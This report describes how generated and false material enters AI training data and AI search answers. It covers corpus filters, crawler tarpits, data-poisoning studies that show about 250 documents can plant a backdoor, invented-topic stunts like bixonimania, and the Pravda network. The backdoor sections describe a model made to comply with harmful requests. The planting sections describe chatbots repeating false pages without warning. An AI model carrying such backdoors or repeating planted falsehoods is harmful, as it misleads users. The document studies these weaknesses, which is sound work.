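Hawking (2026), in *Can AI Ruin Something as Innocent as Birdwatching?*, describes a possible vicious circle in which altered photographs enter the training data of apps such as Merlin, the apps become less accurate, and well-meaning birdwatchers then submit more mistakes. eBird also warns that the accuracy of its photographs directly affects the accuracy of its apps. Neither Hawking, eBird nor the other coverage of the commentary cites an experiment that measures how altered images affect identification software.

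Researchers could measure how altered photographs affect species identification apps by running correctly identified photographs through popular AI editors and counting how often an app then gives a different name. They could also train copies of an app on data with different proportions of altered pictures, then test them on untouched photographs.

Kyoseva (2026), in *New study maps where AI species identification fails*, reports that a general-purpose AI model misidentified a small marsupial in a camera-trap picture from Colombia. Although the model had the location, it proposed a mammal not known to live in Colombia. The picture was genuine, so the error is evidence of a weakness in the model, not of the effect of editing photographs.

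The harm would probably depend on the label. If the altered oriole had entered a training set as a red-winged blackbird, its appearance would have matched its name well enough. The error would have been in the location, and mattered mainly to software that uses location to narrow down the species. If the photographer had correctly labelled it an epaulet oriole, the software would have learned that epaulet orioles can have red shoulders.

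Altered photographs matter more for rare species. Two altered pictures would make no difference among 10,000 photographs of red-winged blackbirds, but they would be a tenth of the training data for a species with only 20. AI editing tools may also make more mistakes with rare species, because they were trained on fewer pictures of them.

### A sticker for every bird

Some AI-generated images of animals come with scientific names and catalogue numbers. *10 亿 Token 开源万只假鸟， AI 伪科普正在「污染」下一代的常识* (2026), a November article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, describes a free library of AI-drawn stickers that covers 11,011 living bird species and 91 subspecies. An independent developer made it to accompany a birdwatching app.

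The developer's scripts collected photographs from iNaturalist and Wikimedia Commons and arranged them in grids of nine to show the image generator what each bird looked like. Another AI model scored each sticker out of 100. If a sticker still fell short after two more attempts, the developer kept the best version so that no species would be missing. The first public release included 3,388 stickers below the project's pass mark of 80. The developer later re-examined the collection with a different AI standard and announced that every sticker had passed, but no ornithologist had systematically reviewed them.

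Tests during development had produced hummingbirds with the long legs of sparrows, toes merged into a lump, and black eyes on birds whose eyes should be red or blue-green. Birdwatchers found more errors after the release, including thin feet on the peregrine falcon, whose feet are powerful. The developer traced this to reference photographs taken from below, in which feathers and a branch hid the feet. A script had cut away the branch, the generator had made up what was behind it, and the AI reviewer hadn't checked the proportions of the legs.

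Photographers also complained about the use of their pictures. Only 1,986 of the original 11,064 species had reference pictures with open licences, and the developer had recorded no licence for the pictures of another 2,017. The developer offered to remove a sticker within seven days if a photographer objected. Critics on Reddit replied that letting photographers opt out afterwards didn't make up for using their work without permission.

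The developer defends the stickers as illustrations, not field guide plates, and welcomes corrections from birdwatchers. Human artists also simplify birds, and a decorative sticker with the wrong toes does little harm. But the developer also recommended the stickers for nature lessons and children's bird cards, where people would reasonably expect them to be accurate. Releasing first and fixing errors later works for software because users can see when a program crashes, but a child who doesn't know the bird on a card can't see that the picture is wrong.

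The stickers are easy to reuse as reference images because each comes with eBird and GBIF identifiers, and the current licence lets anyone copy the stickers with credit. Many of the photographers behind them allowed less reuse than that. The stickers are not species records, and 爱范儿 doesn't report finding any in a scientific database.

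## How generated pages pass into training corpora

Billions of pages enter a training corpus and almost nobody reads them, so corpus builders rely on programs to filter the raw crawl. Most of these filters are designed to remove menus, gibberish and repeated text. A clearly written generated article can pass them even if it says that peafowl eggs hatch after 40 days instead of about 28.

### The filters, one by one

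FineWeb, a public corpus from the AI company Hugging Face, has the best-documented curation pipeline. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team turned 96 Common Crawl snapshots into 15 trillion tokens. To choose filters, they trained small language models on text with and without each filter applied, then compared the models' scores on standard tests, such as school science questions. A factual error in the text, such as a false hatching time, would lower those scores only if a test question depended on it.

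The first step, text extraction, separates a page's main text from the code, menus and footers around it. It relies on the page's layout, so it keeps all of the peafowl article but might remove a footer saying that a chatbot wrote it.

The next step is language identification. A small classifier scores each text from 0 to 1 for English, and FineWeb keeps texts that score at least 0.65, so fluent English passes whether or not it is true.

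Quality rules then measure simple features of the text. For example, FineWeb drops a page if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters, or if at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines. These features are common in lists of links but rare in articles. *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025) used a language model to label FineWeb's text line by line and found low-quality lines that the rules had missed.

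To remove near-duplicates, the FineWeb team split each text into overlapping runs of five words. They used 112 hash functions, each of which turns every run into a number, and kept the smallest number from each function. If s is the share of runs that two texts have in common, each of these numbers has a probability s of matching. The team sorted the 112 numbers into 14 groups of eight and treated two texts as duplicates if all eight numbers matched in any group:

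probability of a match = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

Two texts that share 75% of their five-word runs have a 77% chance of being matched as duplicates, and two that share half have a 5% chance. The pipeline keeps one random text from each cluster of duplicates. So if ten sites copy the peafowl article, one copy remains, but if a chatbot writes ten separate articles with the same wrong figure, all ten may remain because they share few five-word runs.

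FineWeb also removes duplicates only within each snapshot, so a page that stays online can appear in the corpus several times. Penedo and colleagues tried removing duplicates across all snapshots, which cut the oldest ones by as much as 90%. In a 2013 snapshot, the text that remained was worse than the text they removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. This is probably because good pages stay online longer and so had copies in later crawls.

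Learned quality classifiers are the most selective filters. For a smaller corpus called FineWeb-Edu, the team had the language model Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, then trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings. Keeping only pages that scored at least 3 removed 92% of FineWeb. A model trained on the remaining pages scored 57% on a test of school science, compared with 46% for one trained on unfiltered FineWeb.

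Filters that select educational documents also favor an encyclopedic style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) tested three classifiers used for this and found that the same information scored higher when it read like an encyclopedia. Rewriting in that style would have let in roughly 5% to 7% of the documents the classifiers had rejected. Part of the problem comes from the language model ratings the classifiers learned from. On 100 documents, people following the same instructions as the model gave scores that averaged 0.77 points lower, although the researchers had picked documents on which style made a large difference.

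Some classifiers learned to recognize good text from AI-written examples. According to *Gaperon* (2025), the classifier for the public corpus DCLM learned to distinguish general web text from examples of good text, which were AI-written instructions and popular posts on a Reddit forum for simple explanations. A language model wrote 190,000 of the 200,000 examples of good text used for a classifier in *GneissWeb* (2025).

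### Crawler traps and false code

Zhang and colleagues tested how filters handle deliberately wrong or meaningless text. They studied Poison Fountain's errors and pages from the tarpits Nepenthes and Iocaine. Iocaine's pages contain little except titles, strings of words and links. When the team ran a crawler on their own copy of Iocaine, it found more than four new addresses per request and still had 5,053 to visit when they stopped it after 1,500 requests. On an ordinary site with similar pages, the crawler ran out of addresses after 395 requests.

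The team then searched Common Crawl for the output of eight sites that Reddit users had said were serving such pages. The crawls from January to June 2026 contained 564 distinct documents from three of the sites: 495 from Nepenthes, 55 from a blogger's home-made tarpit and 14 from Poison Fountain. The total excludes 4,353 documents from two sites run by Iocaine's developer, because no Reddit post in the data had disclosed those sites. Even with those documents included, the total is fewer than one in a million captured pages, if the six crawls were about as large as the August 2026 one. The tools' developers run all three sites, so the count is weak evidence about other website owners who use the tools.

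Very few of these pages could have reached FineWeb, because its released version ends in June 2025, when Common Crawl had captured only 53 Nepenthes pages. Two of its crawls together contained 36 of them. The team searched the FineWeb documents from those two crawls and found one of the 36. It includes the words "the Red Sox against the Dutch", and FineWeb's language filter scored it 0.985 for English. This is about what the team expected, since 3.0% of the archived Nepenthes pages passed FineWeb's filters when they ran the filters themselves.

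They also ran larger samples through reproductions of three text pipelines, including the one for C4, an older public corpus. The table shows the share of each sample that the pipelines kept.

| Sample | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nepenthes pages | 5.6% to 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Iocaine pages | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| Raw Common Crawl pages, all languages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
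| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

The pipelines removed most of the tarpit pages. FineWeb's filters also removed 87% of Poison Fountain's text, because most of it looks like technical documentation, not because it was wrong. The same filters removed 99.7% of genuine technical documentation. Most of the raw pages weren't in English, so a fairer comparison is with those that passed language identification. Of these, 33.2% survived FineWeb's filters and 46.8% survived C4's. Poison Fountain's text therefore survived less often than ordinary English pages in FineWeb and slightly more often in C4.

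A reproduction of the data-filtering pipeline for the coding model StarCoder2 kept 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code samples, compared with 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub. Three researchers had checked 164 of the samples by hand and found defects in 66.5%. Of the checked samples that the pipeline kept, 65.2% were defective, so filtering hardly changed the proportion. One sample was valid code with two branches swapped, so it discarded a value when there was one and tried to save it when there wasn't. The pipeline removes near-duplicates, markup, automatically generated files and files with very long lines, but it doesn't check whether the code does what it should. StarCoder2's training code comes from public repositories, so the result applies only if somebody uploads the samples to one.

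A learned classifier did no better at recognizing false text, because these filters test a text's form and not whether it is true. When the team ran DCLM's classifier without the filters that normally come before it, it passed 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text but only 11.2% of real English pages. It also passed 89.7% of Iocaine's pages, which contain no article at all. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which planted web comments survived filtering about as often as ordinary ones (5.5% versus 7.2%).

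### Pictures and captions

Image pipelines work similarly. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025) describes seven stages, with filters that remove small, duplicate, rotated or nearly blank images. Two models similar to CLIP then score how well each image matches its caption, and the pipeline drops poor matches. This helps remove photographs with the wrong caption, but like LAION's filter, it can favour the blue "baby peacock" over a photograph of a real chick, especially if a bird keeper has captioned the photograph "Our newest arrival!"

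Some pipelines also score how attractive a picture is. *LongCat-Image Technical Report* (2025) reports discarding images that scored below 4.5 on LAION's automatic measure of visual appeal, a filter that attractive AI-generated images can pass.

FineWeb, C4 and DCLM have no filter for AI writing, but several image developers try to remove AI images. The LongCat-Image team found that even a small fraction of AI images in the training data could give a model's pictures a "plastic" or "greasy" texture, so they built a detector to remove them. *Z-Image* (2025) describes a similar detector. The pipeline in *From Corpora to Co-Evolving Capabilities* (2026) removes an image only when its detector is highly confident, which keeps more real photographs but also lets more AI images through.

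*MOSS-Image Technical Report* (2026) describes using an AI-image detector and removing duplicates to cut a corpus from about 5 billion images to 3 billion. Many of the 2 billion removed images were presumably duplicates, so the figure doesn't show how many were AI-generated. The developers kept images with watermarks or blurry faces and noted these flaws in the captions so that the model could learn what they were.

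The LongCat-Image and *From Corpora* teams wanted to remove AI images to make their models' pictures look better, not to make them more accurate. A detector that recognized the blue chick as AI-generated would remove it, but it would also remove an accurate AI-generated diagram of a peacock's skeleton and keep a real photograph of a duckling captioned "baby peacock".

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

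Human errors can also pass through these filters and persist despite attempts to correct them. "Vegetative electron microscopy" sounds like a laboratory technique but means nothing. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that a Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a published paper in 2022, and that by February 2025 nearly two dozen articles contained it or a close variant.

Nobody has proved where the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from. In a 1959 article printed in two columns, "vegetative" appears directly across from "electron microscopy". The software engineer Alexander Magazinov suggested that a program digitizing the article had read straight across the columns, and that an AI model might later have picked up the phrase. Readers commenting on Retraction Watch's article suggested a translation error instead. Scanning electron microscopy is a real technique, and the Persian words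 for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. A translation error would better explain why most of the papers containing the phrase had authors from Iran.

By early 2025, publishers had corrected very few of the papers containing the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". Springer Nature had retracted one paper, for several reasons, and MDPI had changed the phrase to "scanning electron microscopy" in another. Elsevier defended it in a third. The journal's editor said it was short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper used it to refer to imaging of cellulose from bacteria.

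By then the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" was also in language models. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, call it a "digital fossil", an error that AI systems preserve and reinforce. According to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, their team found that GPT-3 produced the phrase but older models did not, and concluded that it had probably entered through Common Crawl. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 also produced it.

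The filters described above would probably not catch the phrase, because it is grammatical, it appears in papers that otherwise differ from one another, and academic prose tends to score well for quality. A keyword filter could find it, but Snoswell and colleagues point out in an extract on the site Information for Practice that this would also delete articles explaining the mistake.

### Do newer crawls train worse models?

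Generated text can get into a corpus without making the resulting model noticeably worse. Hugging Face's article *FineWeb* describes a test of this. For each of the corpus's 96 crawls, its developers trained two models with 1.8 billion parameters on 27 billion tokens from that crawl alone. Some crawls produced much better models than others, and models trained on the last few crawls did well.

The developers wondered whether AI-generated text was part of the reason. They counted uses of seven expressions common in ChatGPT's writing, including "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". Their frequency stayed about the same until spring 2023, then rose steeply. If the AI-generated text had been very harmful, models trained on the newest crawls should have been weaker. The developers concluded that the text did not seem to do drastic harm, but warned that this might not hold for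 much larger training runs.

This is only partly reassuring. Crawls differ in many ways, and the developers couldn't explain why some of the older ones did badly, so another improvement could have hidden a small amount of harm. The newest crawls tested also date from early 2024. Visokay and colleagues' estimated growth rates imply that only about 7% of pages were AI-generated then, less than a third of the share in August 2026.

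Nobody appears to have repeated the test on crawls from 2025 or 2026. In 2026 Hugging Face described the old result as "no degradation", which is stronger than the original conclusion. It also cited a 2025 study of more than 1,000 models, but those models trained on web text that a language model had rephrased for training, which is a different mixture from what a crawler collects.

### What corpus builders can do

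A detector could screen text as it already screens images, but this would take a lot of computing. FineWeb-Edu's classifier has 110 million parameters and took 6,000 hours on H100 chips to score FineWeb. The open Pangram detector is built on a model with about 3 billion. If computing time grows in proportion to model size, screening the same text would take roughly 160,000 hours, twice what the FineWeb team used for all the models in their filter experiments. A large AI company could supply that more easily than a public project. For some text, the detector would also catch too little to justify the computing. Visokay and colleagues didn't run their second detector, Binoculars, on pages without English because it had caught only 15% of the generated texts in a multilingual test.

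Even an affordable detector would miss many generated pages. If 328 of 1,000 English-only pages are generated, as in the August 2026 estimate, a detector that catches 72% of those and wrongly flags 3% of human-written pages would leave 744 pages, of which 92, or about 12%, are generated. Human-written bilingual text would be wrongly removed most often, since the open Pangram detector often mistakes it for generated text.

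Developers can use a detector's score to decide how often each text should appear in training, so that a mistaken flag need not exclude a text completely. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, 2025) tested this method on two small models. It prevented collapse in both, and improved them when the training mixture contained enough human writing, but it hasn't been shown to work at the scale of a leading model.

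None of this would catch false statements written by people, and a detector also removes accurate text that a chatbot has only copyedited. Checking the content itself would be more direct, but it is difficult. Zhang and colleagues asked six language models to find the defects in Poison Fountain's output. The models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, where 1 is perfect, while the human checkers agreed with one another at 0.92. Newer models may do better, but running them on trillions of tokens would cost far more than running a small classifier.

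A cut-off date, such as ChatGPT's release in November 2022, is an easier and more reliable way to exclude chatbot text. The date an archive captured a page matters more than the date printed on it, because the owner may have rewritten the page since. *SlopShape* (2026) used this method to collect 2,250 company blog posts as examples of human writing, all from archived copies dated 2008 to 2022.

A training corpus that ended in November 2022 would leave out four years of news, research and software, along with every correction published since. Models trained on the newest crawls also did well in Hugging Face's test, so leaving those crawls out could lower quality. The cut-off also wouldn't remove older errors. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" was in print before ChatGPT existed, but the retraction came in 2024, so the corpus would contain the mistake without the retraction.

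Corpus builders could keep recent text if they took it only from a list of trusted sites. Generated text is rarest on .gov, .edu and well-linked sites. But the best-linked 1% of sites hold only about 29% of the pages that Visokay and colleagues counted, so a list limited to those sites would exclude most of the web, including nearly all small business and personal sites. The listed sites would also have to be accurate, and the microscopy phrase appeared even in journals from well-known publishers.

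Many valuable sites now also block AI crawlers. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that more than 28% of the most actively maintained and important sources in C4 became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024. The effect on models may be limited. According to Common Crawl's summary of a 2025 study by Fan and colleagues, models with 1.5 billion parameters lost almost no general knowledge when trained without sites that had opted out, but they lost more in specialized fields such as biomedical research.

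Combining these methods may be the most sensible approach, though none of these studies tests the combination. Old archives would supply most of the general text, and selected sites would supply recent material. A detector could then lower the weight of doubtful pages instead of deleting them.

### What developers disclose

Good documentation makes it possible to find a false page in a corpus, though it doesn't keep the page out. FineWeb records when Common Crawl captured each document, so Zhang and colleagues could match the Nepenthes page, to the second, with its Common Crawl capture. This confirmed that both came from the same visit.

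Outsiders can't run that check on most commercial models. Penedo and colleagues write that developers often treat their filtering methods as "closely guarded trade secrets", and that even Llama 3 and Mixtral, whose weights are public, were released without their training data. Some developers describe parts of the process. According to statements quoted in Hugging Face's article, Meta used Llama 2 to help build the quality classifiers for Llama 3, and Microsoft included text from language models in Phi-3's training data. Neither company released the classifiers or the filtered data. The Z-Image developers say they filter out AI images, but their source material includes large internal collections, so outsiders can't count the AI images that remain.

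## Deliberate planting of false pages

Unlike someone who publishes an error by accident, a person who wants false text to spread can pick a subject that few true pages cover and word the page to suit a search. How hard this is depends on their goal.

People who plant false pages may want to give a model a backdoor, so that it misbehaves when it sees a trigger phrase but otherwise works normally. They may want to teach it a falsehood, so that it answers an ordinary question wrongly even without a web search. Both are data poisoning, because they change what the model learns. Or they may only want an answer engine to find their page and repeat it, which involves no training and can work within a day.

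### Backdoors

Early research asked how much training data an outsider could alter. Image datasets such as LAION's list the addresses of pictures, and the picture at an address can change after the list is published. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Carlini and colleagues that someone could have altered 0.01% of the image datasets LAION-400M or COYO-700M for about $60. That is about 40,000 or 70,000 pictures, if the datasets' names give their approximate size. The same team argued that an attacker might manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a public text corpus. These estimates don't show what a model would learn from the altered data.

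Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested poisoning attacks on language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They trained 72 models from scratch, and each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a trigger phrase to gibberish. They measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity, or unpredictability, of a model's output. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the trigger didn't work with 100.

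The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and this made almost no difference. The poisoned share of a corpus is:

share = poisoned documents × tokens per document / tokens in the corpus

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

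Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would be about 155,000 documents of this length. For FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, it would be about 8.9 million, which few attackers could manage. If a fixed count is enough, a growing corpus doesn't protect the model, because the attacker still needs only 250 documents and has more places to put them.

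Souly and colleagues didn't test a corpus as large as FineWeb, so applying the count of 250 to one that size is an extrapolation. That count includes only documents that reach training, and filters would remove some of what an attacker published. But two other backdoors also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. One switched a model's output from English to German. Souly and colleagues added the other to Llama 3.1 during fine-tuning, the further training that turns a model into an assistant. It made the model comply with harmful requests, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect.

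The study does not show that 250 web pages would put a backdoor in a finished chatbot. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, and the team didn't test whether backdoors from the first stage of training survive realistic safety training. Gibberish is also a simple behaviour to teach, and a backdoor that made a model carry out a harmful task might take more examples.

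### Why a well-known fact is harder to change

A good trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the corpus, so no amount of clean text contradicts what the poisoned documents teach about it. A well-documented fact has many true pages behind it, and their number grows with the corpus. As a rough guide, suppose a model's tendency to give the false answer follows the false share of the pages on that subject:

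false share = false pages / (false pages + true pages)

Only the planted pages contain the trigger phrase, so they make up 100% of the pages with that phrase however large the corpus is. A false claim about an ordinary fact has to compete with true pages. If 1,000 pages in a small corpus correctly give the hatching time of peafowl eggs as about 28 days, and someone adds 250 that give it as 40 days, the false share is 20%. In a corpus 20 times as large, with 20,000 true pages, the same 250 make up only 1.2%. Models don't simply count pages, but the example shows why the result for a rare trigger doesn't apply to a fact like this one. It applies better to an obscure subject, which may have hardly any true pages.

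In the closest experiment on false facts, Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in The Pile, a public corpus, with medical misinformation (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025). The resulting models were more likely to spread medical errors. They could still do well on common benchmarks, according to *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, so a developer who relied on those tests might not notice the errors.

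The 0.001% figure is about six times the share that Souly and colleagues needed in their largest model. It is still small, but it may understate how common the falsehoods were among texts on the same subject, which is the comparison that matters. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is a million tokens. If all of those tokens are misinformation about one drug, and the corpus contains another million tokens of accurate text about that drug, half of the training text about it is false.

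In the study's supplement, the most frequent medical terms in The Pile relate to depression, strokes and blood pressure, while the names of specific medicines are among the rarest. The same number of false pages would therefore make up a larger share of the text about an uncommon medicine than of the text about strokes. The team changed the dataset directly, so the experiment shows what models learn from misinformation, not how easily misinformation gets past a crawler and filters. According to *Don't Trust Doctor LLM*, a check the researchers proposed could catch about 90% of the harmful content.

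Similar manipulation can work on image generators, which may have few examples of a given subject. Zhang and colleagues report that Nightshade, a tool that lets artists alter their pictures to disrupt training, can corrupt what Stable Diffusion XL produces for a prompt with fewer than 100 images. People downloaded the tool 250,000 times within five days of its release. Later research found that such alterations lose strength when developers adapt their training or just upscale the pictures, so the number of downloads is a poor guide to how many models Nightshade has affected.

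### A disease and a hot dog contest

In early 2024 Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented bixonimania, an eye condition supposedly caused by blue light from screens. Her team published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not been peer reviewed). Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes the clues they left. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser", the funders included the Galactic Triad, and at least one paper stated that it was made up.

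That April, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms fitted. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease. They are weak evidence that the chatbots had used the planted pages, because a chatbot can make up a plausible definition for an unfamiliar word. Other answers were to questions about discoloured eyelids, and the name's appearance in those is hard to explain without the planted pages.

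In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalls that when she described the symptoms of bixonimania, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other conditions. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned screens.

She designed the experiment to show her students how text gets from Common Crawl into language models. The early answers probably came from web searches instead, because the first blog post appeared in mid-March 2024 and the chatbots were using the name in April, which left very little time to crawl the page, filter the corpus and train a new model. Later answers could have come from either web searches or training data.

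The bixonimania experiment lasted about two years. A peer-reviewed journal published a paper that cited one of the preprints and described the disease as an emerging condition. Osmanovic Thunström believes the paper made the chatbots treat the disease as more credible, though she doesn't describe a comparison that would isolate the paper's effect. The journal retracted the paper in March 2026. Several AI systems began giving corrected answers after *Nature* reported on the experiment in April.

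The BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his own website that falsely ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he recounts that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the claim within 24 hours. Hardly anyone had ever searched for this information. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* describes Google's record of search interest in the topic as a flat line.

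Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider then tried to take the title from him with an article about a later contest in Paris, also fictional, but the chatbot she was trying to fool still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks this happened because his claim had by then also appeared on several blogs and in his own BBC article, even though the BBC article said it was untrue. This is only one attempt, but it suggests that the first falsehood to fill a data void can be hard to replace with another.

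Companies exploit the same weakness to sell things. Germain found AI answers that drew on a fake study of a medical product and on self-promotional financial advice. He also cites a study that asked ChatGPT for the best product of a given kind. In about 44% of cases, ChatGPT referred to a list in which a company had ranked itself first. A buyer who saw that the company had published the list would probably give it less weight.

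### Larger tests of invented topics

Single stunts can't show how often planting works, because people report the ones that succeeded. Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (*Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, 2026) set up 56 topics on which little or no reliable information existed and published one page about each. They then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The planted page appeared in 31% of the tests, and when it did, the answer nearly always used its content and linked to it. Excluding pages on the least visible sites, the rate was 42.3%.

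Only 26.8% of the answers that used or cited a planted page included a warning about it. Asking sceptically helped slightly at most. The sample was large enough to rule out that a sceptical tone or a different model would halve a planted page's odds of success, but not to rule out smaller effects.

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) describes a test of ten invented topics on ten AI search platforms. The researchers published three posts on each topic and asked the platforms three questions about it every day for a week. Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a planted post. Doubao, Perplexity and Yuanbao cited the posts most widely, and DeepSeek never did. No platform cited the posts on one topic, apparently because the platforms misread its name and searched for something else.

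The average of 32.4% may therefore be a poor guide to any one platform. *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026), which appears to cover the same study, reports that four tools that search the English-language web cited one made-up concept within a week, but that the other topics mostly failed.

Both studies measured what happens after someone asks about the planted topic. A person who has never heard of an invented supplement won't ask whether it is safe, so a propagandist or seller has to spread the name first, for example in a parents' forum. During breaking news, this isn't necessary because people are already searching for the name. After the 2017 shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas, people searched for the town's name before reliable reports existed and found pages that falsely blamed left-wing groups. Guerra and colleagues assumed that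 people were already asking about the planted topic, so their 31% is not the chance that an ordinary question gets a planted answer.

Competition from genuine pages makes a large difference. In the experiment by Yu, Kim and Kim, where each query had ten genuine pages, the answers almost never cited altered ones. Their altered pages were also cruder, which may explain part of the gap between the two results, but the gap is in the direction we would expect from data voids.

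### The dispute over the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that spreads pro-Russian claims. Some researchers suspect it publishes for AI systems as much as for readers. The Daily Declaration (2025) relays an account of a January 2025 roundtable in Moscow from NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. At the roundtable, John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer with asylum in Russia, said that by spreading Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". His remark is evidence of what he hoped to do, but it doesn't show that anyone has done it.

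NewsGuard's audits show that chatbots repeat false claims in the news, including some that Russia promotes, and Euronews (2025) reports that some chatbots cited Russian disinformation campaigns as sources. Alyukov and colleagues, whose work Guerra and colleagues summarize, accept that Kremlin-linked sites turn up in chatbots' answers, but attribute this to data voids (subjects that lack reliable pages) rather than to the network flooding the web. If they are right, chatbots should repeat such claims mainly on those subjects, and publishing accurate pages should help. If the volume of the network's pages is the cause, chatbots should repeat the claims on well-covered subjects too.

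The choice of questions affects the results a great deal, and no two of these tests asked the same kind.

| Test | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, June 2025 | 30 per chatbot, based on false claims in the news | 28% of answers repeated the claim |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | One neutral and one leading question on each of 15 false claims from Russia, China and Iran | About a quarter of answers failed to debunk the claim |
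| Guerra and colleagues | Questions that named a topic with little reliable coverage | 31% of answers included the planted page |

The June 2025 figures come from NewsGuard (2025) and the 2026 figures from NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Both tests used falsehoods already in circulation, so they estimate how chatbots respond when someone asks about one. Google told NPR that such questions are "rare" and don't represent normal use. That objection is fair, because the tests don't measure how often chatbots repeat falsehoods in normal use, but the rates still matter to someone who has seen one of these claims on social media and wants to check it.

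*Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* (beSpacific, 2025) describes a later NewsGuard audit, in which the share of all questions that chatbots answered with false claims rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later. Over the same period, the share they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero as they gained access to live web search. Among the questions they did answer, the false share rose less, from 26% to 35%. The share of all questions that received neither a falsehood nor a refusal also rose, from 51% to 65%.

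Several findings favour the data-void explanation. In NewsGuard's June 2025 audit, the claim chatbots repeated most was that a Chinese military plane had secretly flown to Iran during Iran's war with Israel, a breaking story with little verified information. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that a working paper had found more errors where questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. NPR's own test found that AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at about the same rate as ordinary search links, and that chatbots were less likely than pages of search results to leave the false claims unchallenged. The AI summaries above search results did worse than either.

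Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that several models gave misinformation about false claims both before and after it had written about them, so publishing a correction doesn't always fix the answer. Chatbots also differ in how they handle sources on the same subject. When NewsGuard asked how many Taiwanese people had signed a petition to impeach their president, Copilot cited one of a network of 13 fake news sites reportedly controlled by the Chinese government. When NPR asked ChatGPT a similar question, it pointed out that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media.

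For answers based on web searches, data voids explain more of this evidence than volume does. The Pravda network can still do harm, because it publishes constantly and is well placed to fill a void within hours of an event. Audits of chatbots with web access can't show whether its articles have also changed what models learn in training. To test that, researchers would have to ask the same questions with web search turned off, and compare models trained before and after the network's articles entered the crawls.

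## What training on generated data does to later models

Generated pages could make later models worse even if nobody plants false ones on purpose. A model learns its training data imperfectly, so a second model trained on the first one's output picks up the first one's errors and adds its own. Small experiments reliably produce model collapse when each round's generated data replaces the earlier data. But developers usually add new data to old data, which makes a sudden, general collapse unlikely, though the loss of rare facts and unusual images is harder to rule out.

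### Why copies of copies lose variety

Suppose the weights of adult peahens follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², a measure of spread. Someone weighs M birds and fits a new curve to the results. The fitted mean is the average weight, x̄, and the fitted variance is the average squared distance from x̄. This variance tends to be slightly too small, because x̄ sits in the middle of this particular sample:

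Σ(x − x̄)² = Σ(x − μ)² − M(x̄ − μ)²

On average, the first term on the right is Mσ² and the second is σ². Dividing the difference by M gives:

expected fitted variance = σ² × (1 − 1/M)

In the next round, the M weights come from the fitted curve instead of real birds, and the variance shrinks again. After t rounds, the expected variance is σ² × (1 − 1/M)^t. With M = 100, each round removes 1% of the remaining variance on average, and about 37% of the original is left after 100 rounds. With M = 1,000,000, 99.99% would be left after 100 rounds.

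Dividing by M − 1 instead of M corrects the bias, so the expected variance stays the same from round to round. But *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the variance in any one run still shrinks towards zero. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. If that factor were 1.5 half the time and 0.5 the other half, one round of each would leave 75% of the original variance. The average across runs stays the same because the variance grows a lot in a few of them.

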